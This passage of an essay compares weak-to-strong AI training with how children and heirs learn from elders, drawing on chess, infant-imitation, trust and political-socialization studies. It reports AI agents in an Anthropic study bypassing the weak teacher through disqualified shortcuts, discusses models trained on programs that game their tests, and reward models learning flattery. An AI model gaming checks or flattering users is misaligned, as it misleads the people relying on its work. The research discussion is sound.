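Those chess students had another source, however. Burns and colleagues report that the pretraining data included recorded games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a good club player. These players did not always choose the best move, but a student with a very weak supervisor had already been trained on much better chess than its supervisor could provide.

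Burns and colleagues call this problem "pretraining leakage". Their student models were pretrained on text written by people, who are better at most of the tasks than the small supervisor models. A student that corrected its supervisor may therefore have been relying on what people had written, much as an immigrant's daughter relies on the neighbours.

Their experiment with images was an attempt to remove the leak. AlexNet was the supervisor, and the students were two DINO models, which had never seen category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers left each DINO network as it was and fitted only a linear probe to AlexNet's labels. They then tested the results on 10,000 other photographs:

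| Student | Supervisor correct | Student correct | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

Both students beat AlexNet, and their PGRs are in the same range as many on the language tasks. Leakage therefore can't fully explain why students surpass their supervisors. As in chess, the student with the higher ceiling recovered a smaller share of the gap, although it got more pictures right.

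The students probably succeeded because they had already learned which pictures resemble each other. If AlexNet labeled most of a group of similar pictures correctly, a probe will tend to give the whole group that label, including the pictures AlexNet got wrong. The probe would have no way to correct a group that AlexNet consistently mislabeled. What the DINO models had learned from pictures would therefore have helped more against erratic errors than systematic ones, as Simon's way of learning did.

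### The world or more elders

There is a good case that pretraining gives a model access to the world, and not only to more elders. The DINO models learned from photographs, which are physical evidence of a kind, even if people chose what to photograph. Text contains measurements, experimental results, and computer code alongside its output. It also comes from many people, so a model that has read them all can know more than any one of them does. If nine people are each right about something 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 73 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure rises to about 98 per cent.

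But the calculation fails if the witnesses copied each other. If all 101 took their opinion from the same book, the majority is right only as often as the book is. A model trained only on books from before 1500 would have read many authorities who claimed that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. A child of the time could have tested this by dropping a heavy stone and a light one from a wall, but the model could only have read about experiments that someone chose to do and write down.

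The closest human comparison to a model trained on text is probably a well-read person who has never left the library. That person may be able to check claims about settled questions almost as well as someone who can observe the world, but on unsettled questions they will find only the opinions of other elders.

In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, the supervisor was a small model and the student's library was written by people, so the library could correct the supervisor. When people write the labels, they share many misconceptions with the people who wrote the library. The student still has the library as well as its labels, but the library is much less independent of them than it was in the experiments.

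### Answers that can be checked

In addition to using pretraining and human labels, developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks where the code must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

A model can learn from scored attempts without being shown how to solve the problem. In a simple version, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the average. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25.

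Heirs can check their own work when they can see the consequences of their actions, as the Polgár sisters could in their games. DeepMind's AlphaZero went further in 2017. It learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human. It didn't need an elder's judgement because the rules of chess determine who has won.

Training of this kind weakens the third view's claim that student models lack the means human heirs use to succeed. But it requires a reliable check, and weak-to-strong research is mainly about tasks for which nobody can write one. It may also make supervision harder. Burns and colleagues expect weak labels to be less effective at drawing out knowledge that a model gained without seeing people display it, for example through trial and error.

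### Two shortcuts

In Anthropic's 2026 study, AI agents found unintended ways to get answers without relying on the weak teacher. In mathematics, one agent bypassed the teacher by having the strong model pick the most common answer. In a coding task that involved predicting whether a program was correct, an agent realized it could run the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified both entries.

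Only the second agent had found a way to check anything against the world. Picking the most common answer is a majority vote, so it fails wherever most of the voters share a mistake. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A vote among them could easily settle on 10 cents, while adding up the two prices would expose the error.

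Running a program to see whether it works is normally good practice. It counted as cheating in the experiment only because the code task stood in for work that nobody can check so easily. A high score reached by either method would not carry over to tasks without such a shortcut.

### When access leads away from the intent

An heir who can check things without his elders may correct their mistakes and still move away from what they wanted. An immigrant's son who picks up the local accent on the playground also gains a reason to stop speaking his parents' language, which they may very much want him to keep. He learns correctly from the other children how people around him talk, but they can't teach him what his parents hoped he would keep.

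Results can also mislead if they measure only part of what matters. The farmer wants his land to stay fertile for his grandchildren. His daughter may plough one field by each method in a dry year, when little soil washes off, and find that her father's method produces as much grain as the other. She tested the methods fairly, but a single harvest is too short a time to show which one keeps the land fertile.

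Models face the same problem with automatic checks. Suppose a company wants a program that deletes expired accounts, and the tests check only that those accounts are gone. A program that also deletes the backups will pass. If a student model runs the tests and equates "safe" with passing them, it will dismiss the label "this program is unsafe" as a mistake, even though the label is correct and the tests missed the deleted backups.

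Access helps most when what the learner can check is close to what the elder intended. In chess they are nearly the same, because László Polgár wanted his daughters to win games. For an unusual personal taste, such as the invented reader's love of poems about the sun, the elder's labels may be the only evidence, and a student that trusts other sources more will get that taste wrong.

### Varying access with the labels held fixed

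None of these cases changes a learner's access while keeping everything else the same. An experiment with models could. A weak supervisor would judge several thousand programs as right or wrong, making some erratic errors and one systematic one, such as rejecting every program that calls itself. Identical copies of a strong model would all get exactly the same labels, but with different access:

| What the student gets | What it tests |
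|---|---|
| Weak labels only | What the student can do with its pretraining alone |
| Labels and a programming manual | Written knowledge from other people |
| Labels and the opinions of several other weak models | Other teachers, who may share the supervisor's errors |
| Labels and permission to run 500 of the programs | The consequences of acting |
| Permission to run 500 programs, but no labels | Whether the labels contributed anything |

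Each group with labels would need its own comparison student, with the same access but correct labels, because access also raises the ceiling that this student sets. Suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time. With weak labels only, the student might reach 75 per cent against a ceiling of 90, for a PGR of 0.5. With permission to run programs as well, it might reach 90 against a ceiling of 98, for a PGR of about 0.79. But if a student that could run programs and had no labels also reached 90, the improvement would not come from learning from a weak supervisor.

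The three views predict different results. If capable heirs recover what their elders meant, the student with labels only should do almost as well as the others, even on programs that call themselves. If heirs copy errors they could have noticed, the student should keep rejecting those programs even after running some of them successfully. Students in the wheel experiment had five attempts each but mostly stayed within the theory they had inherited, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If heirs succeed by means a student model lacks, the systematic error should persist in students with labels only and shrink as access increases.

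The researchers could test whether access to the tests also misleads students by adding a requirement that can't be checked by running the program, such as leaving the backups alone, and having the supervisor correctly label which programs meet it. A student that learned to trust the tests over its supervisor would then get better at spotting programs that work but worse at spotting programs that do damage.

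The experiment leaves out a learner's own experience of benefit and harm. The farmer's daughter cares about the harvest because she will go hungry if it fails. A student model can read that hunger is bad, and a developer can give it a low score when a simulated harvest fails, but nobody knows how to give it a similar reason to care.

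## How heirs judge what an elder means

A learner who cannot check an answer can still consider why the teacher gave it. Suppose the farmer's daughter sees her father plough a field straight downhill. She will do the same if she treats this as an instruction. But if she treats it as evidence of what he wants, she may notice that a fallen tree blocked the other route and conclude that he would normally have ploughed along the contours. The view that heirs recover their elders' intent depends on heirs treating lessons as evidence in this way, because those who treat lessons as instructions will copy their elders' mistakes.

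### The lamp and the blanket

The best-known evidence that infants consider an adult's reasons comes from an experiment with a lamp that lights up when pressed. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, describes the original version, which two of them published with Harold Bekkering in 2002. An adult lit the lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this while she held a blanket around herself with both hands, and others saw her do it with her hands free. A week later, 69 per cent of those who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

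The researchers concluded that infants imitate rationally. An adult whose hands are full has an obvious reason to touch the lamp with her head, but that reason doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free. If the adult could have used her hands and still uses her head, she may know something about the lamp that the infant doesn't.

The experiment involved only 27 infants, and others have since disputed the explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got almost the same result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the free-handed adult and 4 of 14 copying the adult whose hands were full. But they suspected that the sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants. For another group, the adult wrapped herself up five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant using her feet. Her hands were still full when she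 lit the lamp, and the infants had had longer to notice this, yet 11 of 15 used their heads, when the original explanation predicts that few would.

Another proposal is that infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are there too. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the results behind this proposal have other explanations. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* and found no significant difference between those who saw the adult's hands and those who didn't. But the adult in their study never pretended to be cold, so the children had less explanation for the blanket.

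Király and colleagues now reject the explanation in its original form, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rational thinking. They repeated the experiment with 69 infants. The adult made eye contact with some infants and called them by name, and ignored the others. Infants copied less when the adult's hands were full, but only if she had engaged with them. The researchers think this engagement leads infants to expect a lesson, and so to look for the point of anything the situation does not explain.

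The infants who copied the adult also didn't reproduce the movement exactly. Of 28 who used their heads or tried to, only three touched the lamp with the forehead, as the adult had. Others used their mouths, noses or cheeks. They seem to have learned that the aim was to touch the lamp with the head, much as the toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment worked out what an adult was trying but failing to do. But the lamp experiment is weak evidence that infants reason about an adult's circumstances, because distraction explains Beisert and colleagues' results better. It also doesn't show infants correcting a mistake, since using her head made sense for an adult whose hands were full.

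### What a lesson leaves out

Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher does not show them. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 children aged four and five a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a hidden mirror. The researchers varied how the children found out about the squeak, then let them play:

| How the child saw the squeak | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
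|---|---|---|---|
| An adult taught it | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An adult taught it, then had to leave suddenly | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An adult seemed to find it by accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had received a complete lesson explored the toy least. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that these children reasonably inferred the toy did nothing else, because a helpful adult who knew the toy would have shown everything it did. Children can't infer this when the adult leaves in the middle of the lesson or has only just found the toy.

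In a second experiment, 64 children either received the lesson or watched it from a distance. Children who received it found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard an adult teaching another child found a similar number, 0.75. Those who overheard the same lesson given to their own parent found 1.31. This last group may have assumed that a lesson for a grown-up would leave out different things. They may also have paid less attention, though they learned about the squeak equally well.

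Somewhat older children can allow for a teacher who leaves things out. Six-year-olds explore a toy more widely if the person showing it earlier failed to mention what another toy could do.

When an elder teaches everything he knows, an heir may wrongly conclude that there is nothing more to learn. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before teaching them, especially when the teacher knows little. Similarly, some of the methods that Anthropic's agents devised record the strong model's own judgments before training it on any weak labels.

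### How much to trust the teacher

Bonawitz and colleagues express this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

belief after the lesson ∝ belief before the lesson × chance that the teacher would give this lesson if the belief were true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to do one thing or several. Someone who finds the squeak by accident would be about as likely to do so either way, so the child's estimate that the toy does several things stays at 50 per cent. But a helpful teacher who knew of several functions might stop after showing one only 10 per cent of the time. If she shows only the squeak, the child's estimate falls to about 9 per cent.

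The same rule applies to mistakes. Suppose the farmer's daughter is 80 per cent sure that ploughing along the contours is better, and then sees her father plough downhill. How sure she should be afterwards depends on what she thinks of him:

| What she believes about her father | How sure she should still be about the contours |
|---|---|
| He is right 60% of the time | 73% |
| He is right 80% of the time | 50% |
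| He is right 95% of the time | 17% |
| He is right 95% of the time, but there was an even chance that a fallen tree would leave him no choice | 68% |

When there are two options, an heir should overrule an elder's deliberate choice only if she is more confident in her own view than in his reliability. The more reliable and deliberate he seems, the less she should correct him. An elder who is usually right will therefore pass on a larger share of his mistakes than one who is often wrong, even if the heir reasons perfectly.

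A learner who copies a teacher's error may be doing so because the teacher is usually right, not because the learner treats lessons as instructions. A learner who is 80 per cent sure of an answer will do better on average by deferring to a teacher who is right 95 per cent of the time. To tell the two kinds of learner apart, a researcher has to keep the lesson the same and change the reasons for trusting the teacher.

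*Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) reports an experiment with 67 children, mostly aged between three and five. A puppet tried to identify a toy hidden in a tunnel and was wrong three times. In one group, the puppet's mistakes were excusable because it had only felt the toy when it needed to know the colour, or had only seen it when it needed to know whether it was hard or soft. In the other group, the puppet had the information it needed and was wrong anyway. The puppet then got the right kind of information about new toys and contradicted the child's guess. Of the children who had seen excusable mistakes, 71 per cent believed the puppet both times, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

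Children don't always make such allowances. In *Identifying unreliable informants* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), a speaker gave familiar objects the wrong names while wearing a blindfold. After the blindfold came off, children still preferred to learn new names from someone who had been accurate. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be more cautious about words, which they will use again, than about one hidden toy.

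The evidence that children notice accuracy itself is stronger. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) tested 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds who had heard one person name things correctly and another name them wrongly went on to learn new words from the accurate one. Three-year-olds did not, though they preferred someone who knew the names to someone who admitted not knowing them. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable person. According to Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), children as young as three can also match the teacher to the task, asking someone good at naming toys for a name and someone good at mending them for a repair.

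In most of these studies, however, children choose between two strangers, whereas an heir often has to decide whether to believe one familiar elder. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that children aged three and four stopped trusting voice assistants and robots that had made mistakes, but kept trusting people who had.

The method that Anthropic's agents built around Bayes' rule estimates how reliable the supervisor is, unlike naive fine-tuning or the confidence loss. This makes it closer to the daughter's reasoning. The formula also predicts the method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4, since a learner with only weak views of its own has little to weigh against the teacher's.

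### Teachers who say they are guessing

An elder can make correction easier by admitting doubt. If the farmer says he is only guessing, his daughter can give his advice less weight without losing respect for what he says confidently. But this works only if his confidence is calibrated, meaning he is right more often when he sounds sure.

Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, studied how people respond when an informant admits to guessing. An informant recommended one of two blocks for making a machine play music, either claiming to be certain or admitting to a guess. The other block then turned out to work better. When later judging new advice, adults gave more credit to informants who had admitted guessing than to those who had been confidently wrong. Four-year-olds' choices fitted a simpler model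 in which only past accuracy matters, and three-year-olds showed little sign of tracking accuracy.

Younger learners tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Juteau (2025) notes that children prefer to learn from a confident person over a hesitant one. Gelpí and colleagues cite a study in which five- and six-year-olds deferred to someone who confidently claimed to know the number of leaves on all the trees in the world. Marking a lesson as uncertain therefore helps mature learners more reliably than young ones.

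A weak label can carry a similar mark, as a probability. Suppose a student model is 80 per cent sure that the answer is "no", and its supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 95 per cent. If the student takes that probability at face value, its confidence in "no" should fall to 17 per cent, as in the daughter's case. But if labels with that probability are right only 70 per cent of the time, its confidence should fall only to 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. An overconfident label can therefore lead the student to copy an error it would otherwise have corrected.

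When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues' students recovered more on the language tasks, where the labels were probabilities, than in chess, where they were not. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the probabilities. Discarding the less confident labels helped only when a large share of the labels were wrong. Signs of uncertainty also cannot reveal mistakes that a supervisor makes confidently, such as common misconceptions.

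### Inferring the concept behind weak answers

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that treats weak answers as evidence of what the supervisor was trying to do. The paper describes a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas or ways of explaining things. The weak model demonstrates the right concept but executes it badly, so the strong model has to identify the concept and then carry it out with its own abilities.

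In one experiment, weak models taught a strong one to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, a weak model answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such answers taught it the style but damaged its other abilities. When the researchers asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it gave none and told them, in pirate style, to come up with the words. Before the training, it had answered easily.

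The researchers call their alternative refinement. They put some of the weak model's questions and answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, then have the strong model answer the remaining questions. They fine-tune the strong model on these new answers instead of the weak model's. With the examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the question about Billy the Kid in the style of a pirate and named Paul Newman.

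They compared this with versions of two of Burns and colleagues' remedies. Bootstrapping used GPT-3.5 as an intermediate teacher. They could not apply the confidence loss to a commercial model, so they paired each question with both the weak model's answer and the strong model's own. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the results for GPT-4o-mini from 1 to 10. Averaged over four weak teachers, the scores on a test of truthfulness were:

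| Method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Bootstrapping passed on both the style and the mistakes. The substitute for the confidence loss kept out many of the mistakes but also much of the style. Only refinement did well at both passing on the style and keeping out the mistakes, although on a second test it passed on less of the style than bootstrapping did. In mathematics, refinement improved GPT-3.5, whereas naive fine-tuning often made it worse. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either method.

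Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong training succeeds only if the student ends up better than it was before training. A student can beat a poor supervisor, and so have a positive PGR, while losing ability it already had, as some of Burns and colleagues' chess models did.

The researchers prove that, in a simplified model, the influence of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. If each example reduced the odds of a wrong concept by a fifth, 20 examples would cut them to about a hundredth of what they were. A noisier teacher's examples might each reduce the odds by only a tenth, and the same result would take 44 examples. A bad teacher can therefore still convey the idea with enough examples.

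The proof has two conditions that limit how far it applies to human supervisors. The strong model must already know the concept, so it could not have guessed that an invented reader likes poems about the sun. The weak teacher's mistakes must also not resemble any other concept the strong model knows. A pirate's factual errors meet this condition fairly well, since they have little in common except the style. But if a person's answers repeat popular myths, the most likely concept behind them may be "what someone who believes these myths would say". More examples would then make the strong model surer of the wrong concept. A model could therefore also become a human simulator by treating the labels as evidence.

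Burns and colleagues may have got worse results when they put weak labels into prompts because a "yes" or "no" has no cue, such as a pirate accent, to help separate the supervisor's purpose from its mistakes. Neither team makes this comparison.

### Explaining a flaw away

When the people training a model know how its examples are flawed, they can put the explanation in the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, with prompts that explicitly asked for it. For instance, some of the example programs passed the tests provided but failed on other inputs, so the researchers changed the prompts to request such programs. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the skill that the examples also taught.

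In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the researchers pick one of three such prompts at random for each training example and put it before the user's first message. The prompt is absent when people later use the model.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as "explaining away", the ordinary reasoning by which one cause makes another unnecessary. If the ground is wet and the sprinkler is on, there is less reason to think it rained. A simplified version of its formula is:

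pressure to learn a behaviour = ln (how common it is in the training examples / how common the model would already make it, given the prompt)

Suppose half the training programs cheat on the tests, and the model would normally cheat 1 per cent of the time. Training has to make cheating 50 times as common, a pressure of 3.9. If a prompt that asks for cheating already raises the rate to 40 per cent, training has to make cheating only 1.25 times as common, a pressure of 0.2. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it.

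The blanket in the lamp experiment was supposed to do the same for infants, by explaining the odd head movement so that they had no need to learn it. The inoculation researchers do not draw this parallel, and their results do not require the model to understand anyone's reasons. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that the prompt simply reduces the overall pressure on the model to change. It found that only prompts whose meaning fitted the behaviour worked, and it warns that something in a later prompt may still trigger the behaviour.

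For honest errors, the main difficulty is knowing what is wrong with the examples. A developer who discovered that a supervisor misjudges long questions could put that in the prompt. But the supervisor makes the mistake because he doesn't notice it. A wrong explanation could also do harm, since calling a correct lesson a quirk in the prompt would reduce the pressure on the model to learn it.

### Giving reasons

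Parents often give reasons for their rules, and psychologists have long studied whether this helps. Martin Hoffman used the term "induction" for discipline in which a parent points out how the child's behaviour affects someone else, rather than threatening punishment. In Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow's account, a child must perceive a parent's message accurately and then accept it before adopting the parent's value.

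Recovering what an elder means is different from replacing it with one's own aim. A daughter who runs the farm for a quick profit may have understood what her father wanted without accepting it. A clear reason helps her understand what he wants, but she may still not want it herself.

Some of the reasons elders give also state a purpose, while others state a theory about the method. A daughter told to "plough this way so that the soil stays on the hill" knows the purpose, and if she understands erosion, she can see that the method defeats it. "Plough downhill because water drains best that way" gives her a theory, which may be as mistaken as the method. In the wheel experiment, students who inherited a partial theory mostly tested designs that fitted it. A stated purpose should therefore help recovery more than a stated theory, although the wheel experiment did not compare the two.

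Developers have a practical reason to want models to learn purposes. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that training on narrow sets of behaviours unexpectedly changes how models behave elsewhere. The researchers studied 66 values that developers want models to have, and tried to predict how training a model on one would affect its behaviour on others. Predictions based on the model's internal activity as it applied a value were considerably better than those based on a written description of the value. A well-worded reason may therefore be a poor guide to what a model has learned from it.

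A stated reason has one advantage over a bare label, since a more capable learner may be able to check it. Suppose a reviewer marks a program "unsafe" and adds that it never closes a certain file. A strong model can read the program and see that it does close the file, even if the model could not have judged the program's overall safety. A learner that treats the reason as evidence can then discount the label. But if training also rewards the model for reproducing the reviewer's explanations, it will learn to say that programs leave files open when they actually close them.

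## Values, where no answer key exists

Singleton and Newport could score Simon's signs by comparing them with those of native signers' children, and the Polgár sisters' results showed how good their chess was. Values have no such standard. If the daughter of strict parents is lenient with her own children, nobody can look up whether she is right. Her leniency would be recovery if she thinks her parents wanted confident children and chose a poor way to get them, an error of her own if she has misjudged what children need, and replacement if she wants something different for her children from what her parents wanted for her.

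Researchers can't settle this with PGR, because they would have to choose the ceiling according to their own values. Suppose a survey rates hostility to immigrants from 0 to 100, and a father scores 70 and his son 40. If the right score is 0, the son has closed 30 points of a 70-point gap, for a PGR of 0.43. If the right score is 100, as the father may believe, the son has moved 30 points the wrong way and his PGR is −1.

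### How far children resemble their parents

Most researchers therefore measure how closely children resemble their parents. *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (Degner and Dalege, 2013) combined 131 studies of attitudes to other social groups, covering more than 45,000 pairs of parents and children. The average correlation was medium-sized, which by convention means about 0.3. A correlation of that size means that parents' attitudes account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in children's attitudes.

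The size of the correlation depended partly on who described the parents' attitudes. *A Chip Off the Old Block*, a study of ethnic prejudice, used parents' own answers because asking children about their parents may inflate the resemblance. Short questionnaires, however, measure attitudes imprecisely, which makes the resemblance look smaller than it is.

Party loyalty seems to pass from parent to child somewhat more strongly. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, put the usual correlation between American parents and children at 0.3 to 0.6. They quote Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009), who concluded that direct transmission from parents holds up under extensive controls. The 2009 paper used data from a study that began in 1965 with more than 1,600 American high school seniors and their parents, and later added the students' own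 children.

In the same families, parents with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views were significantly more likely to pass them on, according to ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* (2026), a summary of a paper by Clinton Jenkins. This resembles the machine evidence on systematic errors, since a consistent outlook gives a learner a pattern to pick up, but the learner can't tell from the pattern whether the outlook is good.

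Newer studies have found similar resemblance with other kinds of data. *Political socialization, political gender gaps* (Van Ditmars, 2023) found that German and Swiss children's positions on the left–right scale were close to their parents'. *House party?* (Smith and Wang, 2025) used Florida's voter records for more than 683,000 households, each with a registered voter aged 18 to 20 and another aged 35 to 60. The older adults' party helped predict the young voter's party, but so did the party of other young adults at the same address. Because the records don't identify parents, the study is better evidence about households than about parents and children.

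### Shared genes

A daughter may share her father's distrust of strangers because she inherited his nervous temperament, not because she learned it from him. Adoption helps researchers separate inheritance from learning, because adoptive parents and their children normally share no more genes than strangers do. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it measured, parents influenced their children both through genes and in other ways. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home parents provided mattered most for political orientation and belief in equality.

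Parents' influence can last well into adulthood, although it may weaken when children move out. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) found that the family environment was important in adolescence, but that a sizeable genetic influence appeared in people in their early twenties who had left home.

Parents also influence some values much more than others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell, in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins. Parents passed on authoritarianism, a preference for convention and obedience, partly by non-genetic means. Those means passed on hardly any social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, reports the researchers'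 explanation that obedience is a matter of daily household rules, whereas the ranking of groups has less to do with life at home. If so, children mainly learn the values their parents act on in front of them.

### Knowing a parent's party and sharing it

Even when a child's resemblance to her parents has no genetic cause, she may not have adopted their values. Ojeda and Hatemi describe two children of Republican parents. One knows her parents are Republicans and wants to be like them. The other thinks they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to be different. Both match their parents, but only the first has taken on their loyalty.

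Ojeda and Hatemi therefore treat transmission as two steps, in which the child perceives the parent's party and then adopts or rejects it. They used two American surveys that had asked parents for their party, and children for their own party and their parents':

| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child knew the parent's party and adopted it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
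| Child knew it and rejected it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Child was mistaken about it and adopted the supposed party | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Child was mistaken about it and rejected the supposed party | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Number of pairs | 4,963 | 3,466 | 2,048 |

Fewer than half of the children both knew their parent's party and adopted it. Among those who knew it, 67 to 73 per cent adopted it. Among those who were mistaken, about 61 per cent adopted the party they wrongly believed to be their parent's. Many of these children would look like rebels if we compared only their party with their parent's, but they may have been trying to follow a parent they had misread.

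That 61 per cent has another possible explanation. Smith and Wang point out that people who don't know their parents' party may report that it is the same as their own. In that case, the child's party came first and the child only appears loyal to a parent. A survey that collects both answers at the same time can't show which came first.

Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, used three American studies with 4,852 parent-child pairs to look at what affects whether children recognize a parent's party and whether they adopt it. A more political home was associated only with better recognition, and closeness to parents only with a greater inclination to adopt the party. More educated children were no better at recognizing the party and appeared more likely to reject whatever they believed it to be.

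If capable heirs recover what their elders meant, abler children should understand their parents better, and the finding on education fits poorly with that. But education is a rough stand-in for capability, and naming a parent's party takes little insight. A party is also only a means to an end. A miner may vote for one party because he wants secure jobs for working people, and his daughter may vote for its rival because she thinks it will now provide them. The survey would record that she knew his party and rejected it, though she kept the value behind his vote.

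### Political homes and later departures

The children most likely to adopt their parents' politics may also be the most likely to abandon those views later. Dinas (2013), in *Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate*, found this in the United States and Britain. Parents who talk a lot about politics give their children a clear idea of which party to support and an interest in politics. Because of that interest, the children pay more attention to the arguments and events they encounter after leaving home, and some change their minds.

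The changes went in more than one direction. At universities, which Dinas describes as left-leaning, students from politically engaged right-wing homes were more likely to move left than students from less engaged right-wing homes. In the American South of the 1960s, voters moved away from the Democrats over civil rights, and young people from engaged homes led the shift. Someone who thinks the students' views improved on their parents' may well think the young Southerners' views were worse than their parents', so the pattern doesn't show that children from engaged homes correct their parents' errors.

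An heir can also keep one of a parent's values at the expense of another. A daughter who leaves her father's political party may be following his intent if he most wanted her to think for herself, but not if he most wanted her to be loyal to the party. He may have wanted both and never had to choose.

Contact with other people can weaken parents' influence too. In *The Family Transmission of Ethnic Prejudice*, Zagrean, Barni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 22 articles about adolescents and found that parents had less influence on the prejudices of those who had frequent, positive contact with peers of other ethnicities. These adolescents could see for themselves whether claims about their classmates were true, but they could not check in the same way how much weight to give a stranger's interests.

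### Preaching and practice

Elders' labels include both what they say and what they do, and with values the two often conflict. Psychologists have tested which one children follow by having adults preach generosity but act selfishly, or the reverse. In 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek found that the adult's actions affected how much children gave away, but the adult's words did not. Rowcliffe's *115 Children & Generosity* describes a later experiment by J. Rushton with 140 children aged 7 to 11. Children who saw someone donate to charity were more likely to donate themselves, and preaching was less effective.

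The effect does not always appear. In an experiment with 54 kindergarten children and 54 sixth graders, neither the adult's words nor conduct made a significant difference to how much the children gave. In all these studies, the adult was acting a role, so there was no real intent for the children to work out.

Children who copy what an adult does rather than what the adult says may still be judging the adult's values sensibly. Suppose 90 per cent of people who care about charity praise it, but so do 70 per cent of those who don't, and that 80 per cent of those who care give when they get the chance, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A child who starts out thinking it equally likely that an adult does or doesn't care, and then sees the adult praise charity but keep the money, should put the chance that the adult cares at about 22 per cent. The praise raises the odds slightly, but the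 failure to give cuts them by more than three quarters.

This reasoning goes wrong when elders sincerely hold values they fail to live up to. A father who smokes may mean it when he tells his son not to start, and his son would then be wrong to conclude from the smoking that he doesn't mind.

People who label data for AI models can be inconsistent in the same way. A reward model trains on their choices between replies, which are closer to practice than to preaching. If people say they want honest criticism but choose the reply that flatters them, the model learns to prefer flattery. Developers can also write principles for a model to follow, but they then have to decide whether the principles or the choices take priority when the two conflict.

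### Parents' and children's moral reasoning

Psychologists have also compared how parents and children reason about moral questions. The best-known method comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. He scored the reasons people gave rather than their answers. Fear of punishment ranked low, respect for law ranked higher, and principles such as equal rights ranked highest.

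The psychologists Lawrence Walker and John Taylor used this approach with 63 families and tested the children again two years later. The children progressed most when their parents asked for their opinions, checked that they had understood the answers, and offered more advanced reasoning. Parents can therefore help a child reason about values without just handing over their conclusions. But most of these children were less advanced than their parents, so the study is weak evidence about learners who are more capable than their teachers.

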